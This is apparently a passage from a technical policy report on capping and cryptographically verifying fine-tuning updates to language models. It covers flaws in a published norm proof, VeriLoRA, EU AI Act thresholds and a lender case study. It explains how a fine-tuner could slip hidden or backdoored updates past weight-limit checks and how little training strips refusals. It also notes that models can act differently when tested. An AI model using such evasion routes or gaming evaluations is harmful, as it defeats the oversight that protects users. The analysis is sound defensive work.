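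The reported rate would be consistent with an update of about 2.9ε, or with a much lower threshold. A threshold of about 2.3ε would catch 99.6% of spread-out updates at 1.5ε, but it would also reject about 60% of honest updates exactly at the limit.

The test is weaker still for concentrated updates. If only one weight has changed, every projection equals plus or minus that change, so the weight can move by 4.4ε and pass every time. Adding projections would allow an even larger change, since τ grows with m.

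### Where the norm proof goes wrong

The security argument relies on a standard inequality, which says that the chance of a projection larger than t is at most

2 exp(−t² / (2‖Δ‖F²))

This shows that large projections are rare, so a compliant update seldom fails. The proof must also show that an oversized update produces large projections often enough that it seldom passes. Shang and Chen assert that each projection exceeds the threshold with at least some constant probability, and cite the same inequality. But the inequality only gives an upper bound on that probability, so it can't support the claim, and an update that changes a single weight is a counterexample.

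According to the first version, the test rejects any update more than 10% over the limit, with a chance of error below 2⁻³⁰. Using that error probability as δ in the formula raises the threshold. With the higher threshold, the test would catch a spread-out update 10% over the limit only about once in a hundred million attempts, even with 10,000 projections.

The first version also sets the number of projections in proportion to 1/ε², so a limit of 0.05 requires 3,600 times as many as a limit of 3.0. This scaling is statistically unnecessary, because the difficulty of the test depends only on the ratio of the update to the limit, which stays the same when both are multiplied by the same number.

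The timing of the random signs also matters. The first version lists them among the public parameters, which the parties fix before the fine-tuner commits. Someone who knew all 40 sets of signs could easily choose an update of any size whose projections were all zero, by solving 40 equations with 16.8 million unknowns.

The signs should come from a hash of the commitments, but the fine-tuner can then get new signs by changing the random string in a commitment. A spread-out update of 2ε passes about a third of the time, so a cheat would need about three attempts. An error rate of half a percent, though fine for a scientific test, is too high for a proof that a cheat can retry thousands of times in private.

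### Better tests of the norm

A much better test uses the average of the squared projections, which is an estimate of ‖Δ‖F². Each z² equals the sum of all the squared entries of Δ, which is ‖Δ‖F², plus products of different entries with random signs, and those products average out to zero. With m projections, the standard error is at most √(2/m) times the true value, or about 22% when m is 40.

The table compares the two tests, each using 40 projections. The averaging test rejects an update if the root mean square of the projections is above 1.29ε, so it has a 0.5% chance of rejecting a spread-out update exactly at the limit.

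| Frobenius norm of the update | Largest projection, spread-out update | Averaged squares, spread-out update | Largest projection, one changed weight | Averaged squares, one changed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.04% rejected | 0.5% | never | never |
| 1.5ε | 13% | 88% | never | always |
| 2ε | 68% | over 99.9% | never | always |
| 3ε | 99.8% | practically always | never | always |
| 5ε | practically always | practically always | always | always |

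The average of about 1,500 squared projections would distinguish an update at the limit from one 10% above it, with a 0.5% chance of mistaking either for the other.

An exact proof is also possible. The squared Frobenius norm is a sum over all the weights, and the sumcheck protocol, which Liao and colleagues use for matrix multiplication, proves the value of such sums. Each round fixes one variable of a polynomial at a random value, so 24 rounds reduce a claim about 16.8 million terms to a claim about the polynomial at a single random point. The fine-tuner would then prove that the sum is at most ε². They would also have to prove that every committed weight is within a normal range, since otherwise huge numbers could wrap around at q and give a small total. This method has no statistical margin to exploit, and retrying doesn't help because the chance of passing by luck is negligible.

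None of these tests measures the spectral norm, although the first version of the paper claims to bound it. Shang and Chen did not prove this bound. They reason that the inequality above must still hold with the spectral norm in place of the Frobenius norm, because the spectral norm is never larger, but putting a smaller number into the formula makes the bound tighter than the one they proved.

The test would reject the earlier diagonal and random-sign updates practically every time, although both comply with a spectral limit of 0.05. Their spectral norms are only 0.0064 and 0.013. With 40 projections and the same δ, the threshold would be 0.22. Both updates have a Frobenius norm of 0.41, so their projections are typically about that large, and the chance that all 40 stay below 0.22 is less than one in a trillion. The test would also usually accept a rank-one update with a spectral norm of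 1.5ε, which exceeds the limit.

A spectral bound needs different evidence. One possibility is a matrix M such that

ΔᵀΔ + MᵀM = ε²I

where I is the identity matrix. Such an M exists exactly when the spectral norm of Δ is at most ε. The fine-tuner could commit to M and prove the matrix products with sumcheck, allowing a small tolerance for rounding. This would cost more than proving the Frobenius norm, since M is as large as the block itself.

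### The reported runs

Shang and colleagues tested the three protocols together on GPT-2, using the policy that limits rank in attention, norm in the feedforward layers and the number of changed weights in the embedding. The policy applies to 73 blocks: 48 attention matrices, 24 feedforward matrices and the embedding. The complete proof was 1.7 megabytes. It took about 6 minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to verify.

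However, this run simulated the polynomial commitments. The rank protocol, which covers 48 of the 73 blocks, depends on them, so the figures don't measure the resources a working system would need.

The first version reports a test on a Llama-style model with 7 billion weights, which the later version omits. The proof was 3.8 megabytes and took 8.2 minutes to produce on one A100 graphics processor and 310 milliseconds to verify. These figures are hard to reconcile with those in the later version. The model has more than 50 times as many weights as GPT-2, and the prover has to process every weight to commit to it, yet the proof took only about a third longer to produce.

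The verification time is also surprisingly short. Shang and Chen say that the proof combines thousands of block-level proofs, and that verifying one block takes 5 milliseconds for rank, 9 for sparsity and 14 for norm. If blocks were checked one by one, 310 milliseconds would be enough for only 62 blocks, even for rank. The system combines some of the checks, but Shang and Chen don't report how much time this saves in the 7-billion-weight run.

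According to the paper's first version, the system commits to the weights in the norm and sparsity protocols with SHA-256 hashes. These make it easy to reveal a particular weight later, but both protocols need proofs about weighted sums of all the weights. The prover would have to prove that it had recomputed the hashes correctly, which takes a lot of computation, or use commitments with more algebraic structure. The paper doesn't explain how it connects the hashes to the proofs.

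The first version uses a scheme called KZG for the algebraic commitments, which needs a one-time setup based on a secret number. Anyone who kept that number could forge proofs, so the verifier has to trust that the people who ran the setup destroyed it. Shang and Chen point to alternatives that don't require this trust but have larger proofs and slower verification.

### Do short proofs need these three limits?

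Shang and Chen also claim that some structure like norm, rank or sparsity is necessary, but their theorem is false as stated and their argument has several errors. The theorem is that, without such structure, a proof that is secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power must be about as long as the model. If it were true, a regulator would have a strong reason to keep the three limits.

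Shang and Chen's argument that compliance proofs cannot be short starts from a communication problem. Alice and Bob each have a string of n bits. The strings differ in either at most t places or at least 3t places, where t is a fixed fraction of n, and Alice and Bob want to find out which using a single message. Shang and Chen say that the message must have a length proportional to n. They then let Bob treat the strings as two models, produce a compliance proof and send it to Alice. A short proof would solve the problem with a short message, which they say is impossible.

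Bob can't produce the proof, though, because the prover needs both models and he has only one. Alice can't verify it either, because in this setting the verifier also needs both.

The communication problem is also much easier than they say. Suppose the two strings differ either in at most 10% of places or in at least 30%. One party can send the bits at 200 randomly chosen positions. The other will find about 20 differences or fewer in the first case and about 60 or more in the second, so it can tell the cases apart with an error rate of around 0.1%. If both parties know the positions in advance, this takes 200 bits, however long the strings are.

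The theorem has an even simpler counterexample. A verifier who sees both models can count the changed weights directly, so a proof of length zero is enough. The theorem's "unstructured" class, which contains updates with at most t changed weights, is the sparsity class with a large k.

A short proof can show compliance with any limit that a computer can check, provided the proof only has to be secure against provers with realistic computing power. Shang and Chen accept this, and their own protocols aim for the same kind of security. The later version of their paper puts the size of such a general-purpose proof at 192 bytes, whereas the first version said that one for model differences would exceed a gigabyte. The main obstacle is producing the proof, because the prover has to express the whole check as a very long list of equations. Specialised protocols can reduce that work.

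A regulator can therefore consider other limits. For example, the direction limit ΔX = 0, which keeps a matrix's outputs on chosen inputs unchanged, would suit a check with random weighted sums very well.

### Proving the training itself

The protocols so far compare two finished models. Another approach is to prove that the fine-tuner followed a stated training procedure. VeriLoRA, a system by Liao and colleagues, does this for LoRA. It proves every stage of a training step: computing the model's output, calculating the adapter's update, and applying it. The model, adapter and training data all stay secret.

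Most of this work is matrix multiplication, which VeriLoRA proves with sumcheck. Some operations, such as the exponentials in attention, don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications. For these, VeriLoRA uses public tables of 65,536 input–output pairs and proves that each pair in the computation appears in a table. These proofs use whole numbers, so the training has to run in the same rounded arithmetic, and its result can differ slightly from that of ordinary training on a graphics processor.

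Liao and colleagues measured the resources needed for one training step on a single example, using one A100. The commitment column lists the resources needed in addition to those for the proof.

| Model | Producing the proof | Making the commitments | Verifying | Size of the commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion weights | 122 s | 156 s | 1.9 s | 136 MB |
| OPT, 13 billion weights | 249 s | 554 s | 3.7 s | 233 MB |

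An ordinary training step on the 3-billion-weight model takes 0.89 seconds, and producing the proof takes about 137 times as long. (Liao and colleagues describe the gap as about three orders of magnitude, which is larger than the gap in these figures.) At these speeds, proving one pass through 10,000 examples would take two weeks for the smaller model and four weeks for the larger, not counting the time for the commitments. Checking the steps one by one would take over five hours for the smaller model, though other techniques can combine many proofs into one.

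The proofs are also limited to a simple kind of fine-tuning. VeriLoRA adapts only the value matrices in attention and uses plain gradient descent. Most developers instead use Adam, which keeps running averages for every trained weight. Proving full fine-tuning would be much harder, because the proof would have to cover the changes to billions of weights at every step.

A proof of LoRA training establishes a bound on the update's rank, because the adapter's shape is fixed. It doesn't limit the norm, so the fine-tuner would need to prove separately that the final adapter's norm is within the limit.

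A training proof shows that the update resulted from a stated procedure applied to a committed set of examples. A proof that compares finished models doesn't show this, and it accepts any update within the limits, including one that the fine-tuner designed by hand to do harm. But if the training examples are secret, they could still be poisoned, and honest training on them would pass. The auditor would need further evidence about the data, such as a proof that every example came from an approved collection.

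## Which limit should a regulator or platform choose?

The choice depends on what the limit is for. A regulator or platform that wants to keep parts of a model unchanged should specify those parts and require that they be frozen. One that wants to hold a vendor to a declared method should require a separate adapter file of fixed rank. Norm limits are best used to decide when a modified model needs a full evaluation. No limit justifies skipping safety tests, because harmful updates can meet any limit loose enough for ordinary fine-tuning. Existing rules for modified models rely on computing power, tests or plans approved in advance, and no law or technical standard appears to limit changes to the weights directly.

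### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The Act doesn't say when someone who modifies the model becomes a provider too. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) reserves this for modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Its indicative test is

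training compute of the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, roughly six per weight for each token. Training an 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold, a third of that, is 2.4 × 10²³. Full fine-tuning takes as many operations per token as the original training, so a company would have to fine-tune on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. With LoRA it would need about 7.5 trillion, because LoRA doesn't calculate changes to the frozen weights, which is a third of the work in full fine-tuning.

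If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model. For the 8-billion-weight model, this fixed figure is about a seventh of the ordinary threshold.

Modifiers who cross the threshold need to document only the modification, and their copyright policy and summary of training content need to cover only the data they added. If the original model has systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says it expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold. It also says that the guidelines are not legally binding, although it will base its enforcement on them.

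*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, notes that the guidelines don't specify whether successive modifications add up. They also don't specify who is responsible for a modified model below the threshold, though Orrick thinks they imply that it is the original provider. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the threshold never applies to the original provider's own fine-tuning, which counts as part of the same model's life cycle.

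Separate rules cover high-risk AI systems, such as those used for recruitment or credit scoring. A change to such a system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A change of use alone can trigger these rules. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a company that starts scoring credit with a general chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it changes no weights. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) also warns that a new use can move a system into a higher risk tier.

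The compute rules may change. The Commission made reviewing compute thresholds one of its 2026 priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

### Comparison with an approved model

The EU's voluntary code for the most advanced models compares models by their risks and test results. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already completed the full risk assessment or was on the market before the code appeared. The developer must know the reference model well, and the new model must meet three conditions:

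- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the risk in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

The developer of a model with this status need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The developer can also skip independent external evaluation, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

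The second condition would not catch the removal of a model's refusals, because removing them can leave its benchmark scores unchanged. The third condition covers lost safeguards, but only if the developer knows about them. A limit on the update could support a claim that the two models are similar, for example by showing that a separate safety filter is identical in both, but it could not replace a test of refusals.

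### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-based medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release changes that follow it without a new application. For example, a plan might allow a scan-reading device to be retrained on images from a new scanner, provided it still finds at least 95% of tumours in a fixed test.

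The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

Either kind of plan could easily include a weight limit in its description of a permitted change, but it would be much harder to show in advance that every update within the limit is acceptable. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) knew of no technique that would let a provider bound the change in behaviour from a given amount of fine-tuning, and they doubted that one would appear soon. The guarantee that Chen and colleagues derived from random noise is such a bound, but it covers only updates far smaller than ordinary fine-tuning produces.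 For now, a plan still needs tests after each change, as the FDA's plans do.

### Platforms that fix the rank

Some platforms already limit rank, mainly for technical reasons. In 2025 Apple released a toolkit that trains rank-32 adapters for the language model on its devices, which has about 3 billion weights. Developers must train a new adapter for every new version of Apple's model, so their changes don't accumulate. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, accepts adapters only up to a maximum rank that the operator sets (16 by default). Tinker, a fine-tuning service that Thinking Machines launched in 2025, trains LoRA adapters so that many customers can share the same machines.

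These platforms show that a rank limit is practical. A host that runs customers' adapters on its own copy of the base model also knows that the base weights are unchanged. But the platforms chose their limits of 16 and 32 to save memory and computing time, so those limits don't show which ranks are safe.

### Compute thresholds and weight limits

Compute thresholds measure the computation used to modify a model, while the three weight limits measure the resulting change in its weights. Replacing a model with a different one that is free to download takes no training, so it would not count towards a compute threshold, but any tight weight limit would exclude it. Conversely, a long training run uses a lot of compute but may leave the weights close to their starting values.

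| Measure | Who can check it | Changes it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | anyone with reliable records of the training | short harmful training runs, direct edits, substitution of another model |
| Norm | anyone with both sets of weights | small changes in a harmful direction |
| Rank | anyone with both sets of weights, or with the separate adapter | large or harmful changes in a few directions |
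| Number of changed weights | anyone with both sets of weights | large changes to a few important weights |

Cryptographic proofs could in principle let others check that an update obeys the weight limits, though the published norm proof is unreliable. Neither the limits nor the proofs cover changes made outside the model, such as new instructions placed before the user's text or new documents for the model to consult.

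The compute threshold is far too high to catch harmful fine-tuning. Peng, Chen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from Llama-2-7B-chat with five passes over ten examples. If each example had 400 tokens, the run processed 20,000 tokens, compared with the 2 trillion that Meta used to train the original model. The run would have needed about 30 million times more compute to reach the threshold.

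Hacker and Holweg reject any test based only on dataset size, parameter count or the volume of modified data, because even minimal fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment. The same objection applies to weight limits. Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the compute threshold and adding a "consequence scan", a structured review of what could go wrong. Either a large modification or a major risk found in the scan would make the modifier a provider. They accept a threshold as high as one third only because the scan always accompanies it. A weight limit could replace the compute threshold in this scheme, with the advantage that a platform could check it without the modifier's records.

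### Matching the limit to the purpose

The table gives the most suitable limit for each of six purposes. The fine-tuned model should always be compared with the approved model, so that small changes can't add up unnoticed over many releases.

| Purpose | Suitable limit | What still gets through | Companion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep named components unchanged | no changed weights in those components | any change elsewhere, including one that alters the inputs to a frozen component | test what the component is meant to do, in the complete system |
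| Hold a vendor to a declared LoRA method | a separate adapter file with fixed rank and named matrices | large updates, backdoors, removal of refusals | harmful requests, and a check of the training data |
| Cap total movement from a certified model | a relative norm limit for each block | small harmful updates | the original safety tests, repeated |
| Decide when to repeat a full evaluation | norm limits based on ordinary updates | harmful updates of ordinary size | a short safety test on every release |
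| Prevent replacement or wholesale retraining | a rank limit on every matrix, with biases frozen | new behaviour that draws on existing abilities | tests for new dangerous abilities |
| Preserve responses to particular inputs | a direction limit | changed responses to unfamiliar inputs | new prompts that the fine-tuner has not seen |

Freezing works best for a component that does a complete job by itself. If a separate classifier screens a chatbot's answers, freezing the classifier's weights guarantees that it will judge any given text as before. Freezing the chatbot's last ten layers guarantees much less, because changes to the earlier layers alter the input to the last ten.

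If the declared fine-tuning method is LoRA, checking the rank of the separate adapter file avoids the rounding errors that make a rank test on merged weights unreliable. The policy should also limit the update's norm unless the host controls the training settings.

A limit on the number of changed weights is rarely the best choice if the fine-tuner can decide which weights to change. Specifying which weights may change is usually safer.

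### Setting the numbers

Shang and Chen advise a policymaker to run the intended fine-tuning several times and measure the updates. They suggest a norm limit of two to three times the observed norms. They suggest a rank limit equal to or slightly above the adapter's rank, or twice that rank if the method is not known in advance. They also suggest limiting the number of changed weights to the total in the modules that the developer will tune, plus a small margin if the developer uses adapters.

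This advice is a reasonable way to avoid false rejections, which Shang and Chen say would undermine trust in the system. They also want the limits to exclude "clearly adversarial modifications", but the procedure doesn't measure any such modifications, so the limits it produces aren't based on harm.

The margins are also large enough to fit a second update. If a legitimate update has norm 1 and the limit is 2, a fine-tuner could add another update at right angles to it with a norm of √(2² − 1²), about 1.7, and still comply. With a limit of 3, the addition could have a norm of about 2.8. The fine-tuner could therefore do the whole agreed job and have room for a hidden change about two or three times as large. A rank limit of twice the training rank similarly leaves room for a second adapter of the same rank in every matrix. It is also unclear how a policymaker would apply this rule, since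 someone who doesn't know the method won't know the training rank either.

The advice on changed weights sets no limit within the tuned modules, because every weight in them may change. If the allowance applies to the whole model, the fine-tuner could use it to change weights in other modules. A list of the modules that may change is simpler and stricter.

Shang and Chen mention that a policymaker could instead estimate the norm from the learning rate, number of steps and dataset size. This estimate is very rough because it depends on how consistently training pushes each weight in one direction. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 could give a Frobenius norm of about 41 if each weight keeps moving in one direction, but only about 1.3 if each weight moves up and down at random.

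Reference runs can support a much tighter limit with a known rate of false rejections. If 19 runs and the next real update all come from the same process, the real update has a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest norm. A limit set at the largest of the 19 norms would then reject an ordinary update about 5% of the time. With 99 runs, the rate falls to 1%. These rates hold however the norms are distributed, but not if the real training uses a different kind of data or other settings.

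To connect a limit to behaviour, a regulator would need experiments like those Pacchiardi and colleagues outline. Each experiment would systematically vary the strength of one method of modification across several models and measure how much each model's abilities change. For fine-tuning, the measures of strength that Pacchiardi and colleagues list include update size and the number of changed parameters. If strength predicts the change in abilities well enough, a regulator could convert a threshold for one into a threshold for the other.

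A regulator concerned with safety should measure refusals and other safeguards as well as abilities, and include malicious training data in its experiments. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them, so a threshold based on new skills could be far too loose to protect existing safeguards. For some harms, the experiments may well show that no useful threshold exists. For example, in tests by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, norms barely distinguished backdoored adapters from benign ones.

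### A lender's quarterly updates

Suppose a lender uses a certified model with 8 billion weights to score loan applications. An auditor has assessed the complete system, and the lender wants to update it every quarter with recent loans. Credit scoring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the first version needs the full assessment, however little the lender changed the model. The lender wants to agree in advance which later updates can go ahead after a shorter check.

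The compute threshold is irrelevant here. Three passes over 50,000 applications of 500 tokens each come to 75 million tokens, which takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP with LoRA. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, this is a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that fine-tunes this modestly remains only the provider of the AI system and takes on no additional duties as a model provider.

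The lender decides to train rank-8 adapters on two attention matrices in each of the 32 layers and to freeze everything else. Each matrix is 4096 × 4096, so the 64 adapters contain 4.2 million numbers. The lender keeps them in a separate file. Each quarter it trains a new set on the certified model, which prevents the rank from growing.

To set the norm limits, the lender does a pilot run and then 19 reference runs on data from earlier quarters. For each reference run, it divides the norm of each matrix's update by that matrix's pilot norm and records the largest of the 64 ratios. If the largest ratio across all 19 runs is 1.2, each matrix gets a limit of 1.2 times its pilot norm. Using the largest ratio in each run keeps the false-rejection rate at about 5% for the whole model. Separate 5% limits on 64 matrices could reject most ordinary updates.

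| Check | Requirement | If the update fails |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | same hash as the certified file | reject |
| Adapter | rank 8, on the 64 named matrices only | reject |
| Norm of each update | at most 1.2 times the pilot norm | repeat the full assessment |
| Past applications | no more changed decisions than in any reference run | repeat the full assessment |
| Paired applications | no difference in decisions across 300 pairs | reject and investigate |

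The fourth check compares the updated model's decisions on a fixed set of past applications with those of the version the auditor assessed. It also has a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Together, the two checks based on reference runs would send an ordinary update for an unnecessary full assessment at most about once in ten quarters.

In the last check, the two applications in each pair are identical except for a protected characteristic, such as the applicant's sex. If both applications get the same decision in all 300 pairs, the lender can be 95% confident that such differences affect fewer than 1% of similar applications. This check would not detect indirect discrimination, for example through postcodes, so the lender should also compare approval rates between groups. With 2,000 applicants in each group and an approval rate of 60%, a gap of less than about three percentage points could easily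 be due to chance.

The norm limit is tight by Shang and Chen's standard, but it still allows harmful updates. If the pilot norm for a matrix is 0.41, the limit is 0.49, and a legitimate update of 0.41 leaves room for a second update of 0.27 at right angles to it. If every pilot norm were 0.41, the total allowance over all 64 matrices could be 3.9, which is about a thousand times the distance at which the noise-based guarantee for a model of similar size is no better than a coin toss. The lender therefore depends on the tests to find unfair decisions, and on control of the training data to keep out backdoors that the tests would miss.

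### Limits, tests and records

Structural limits have some advantages over behavioural tests. A platform can check thousands of adapters with little compute, and the result does not depend on the choice of test questions. A model also can't distort a weight comparison by behaving differently when it is being tested, an ability that the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists as a possible source of risk. Freezing a component gives an exact guarantee, which no finite set of tests can provide.

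Tests have the more important advantage that they measure what people care about. Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss two kinds. One estimates each model's level in several broad abilities and adds up the differences. The other compares the two models' answers to individual questions and corrects for agreement by chance:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models agree 90% of the time, and two independent models of the same accuracy would agree 70% of the time, the score is (0.9 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or about 0.67. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer comparing abilities to decide whether a model is new, because the result depends less on the choice of questions. But this can miss a model whose tendencies have become dangerous while its abilities stayed the same. They suggest adding a profile of tendencies and leave the details to future work. For checking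 safeguards after fine-tuning, comparing answers to the same harmful requests seems more useful.

Records of the training data and procedure can reveal problems that both other methods miss, such as poisoned examples, but only if the records are accurate and complete. The AI Act does not require anyone who modifies a model to give the original provider this information. Orrick therefore recommends that providers use their contracts to require prompt reports of fine-tuning, give themselves audit rights, and restrict the kinds of fine-tuning customers may do. A contract is probably the easiest place to introduce a weight limit today, because it needs no new law and the provider already has the base weights for comparison.

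For most regulators, the evidence favours using weight limits to decide how much testing an update needs. Every update should have a short safety test, and any that exceeds the limits should have a full evaluation. This would fit well with Hacker and Holweg's proposal to divide testing, in which the original provider tests the base model on general benchmarks and the company that adapts it tests the result in its intended use. They also recommend keeping the base version, so that investigators can tell whether a harmful answer comes from the original model or the modification.

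### Openly released weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can change them without asking for approval. A limit can't prevent this, and people who want to remove a model's safeguards are the least likely to submit their version for a check.

A developer that writes the limit into its licence could also lose an exemption under the AI Act. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but the European Commission requires the licence to let anyone alter the model without restrictions. The Commission accepts proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses, but a licence that allowed only rank-8 updates would restrict changes to the weights, so the developer would probably lose the exemption. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption, so their developers have less reason to avoid such a licence.

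A limit is more useful where someone controls access to customers or users. A hosting platform can subtract the public base weights from an uploaded model and label the model with what changed, for example "rank-8 adapter for this base model, all other weights unchanged". A hospital or bank could then accept only models that have that label and pass its own tests. The label should describe the change without calling the model safe.

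Before release, developers can also use the three limits to describe how easily others could undo a model's safeguards. They could fine-tune the model on harmful examples at ranks 1 and 8 and at several norms, and report how often it still refuses at each setting. If a rank-1 update removes most refusals, the developer knows the safeguards won't survive release and can decide whether the model would be acceptable without them.
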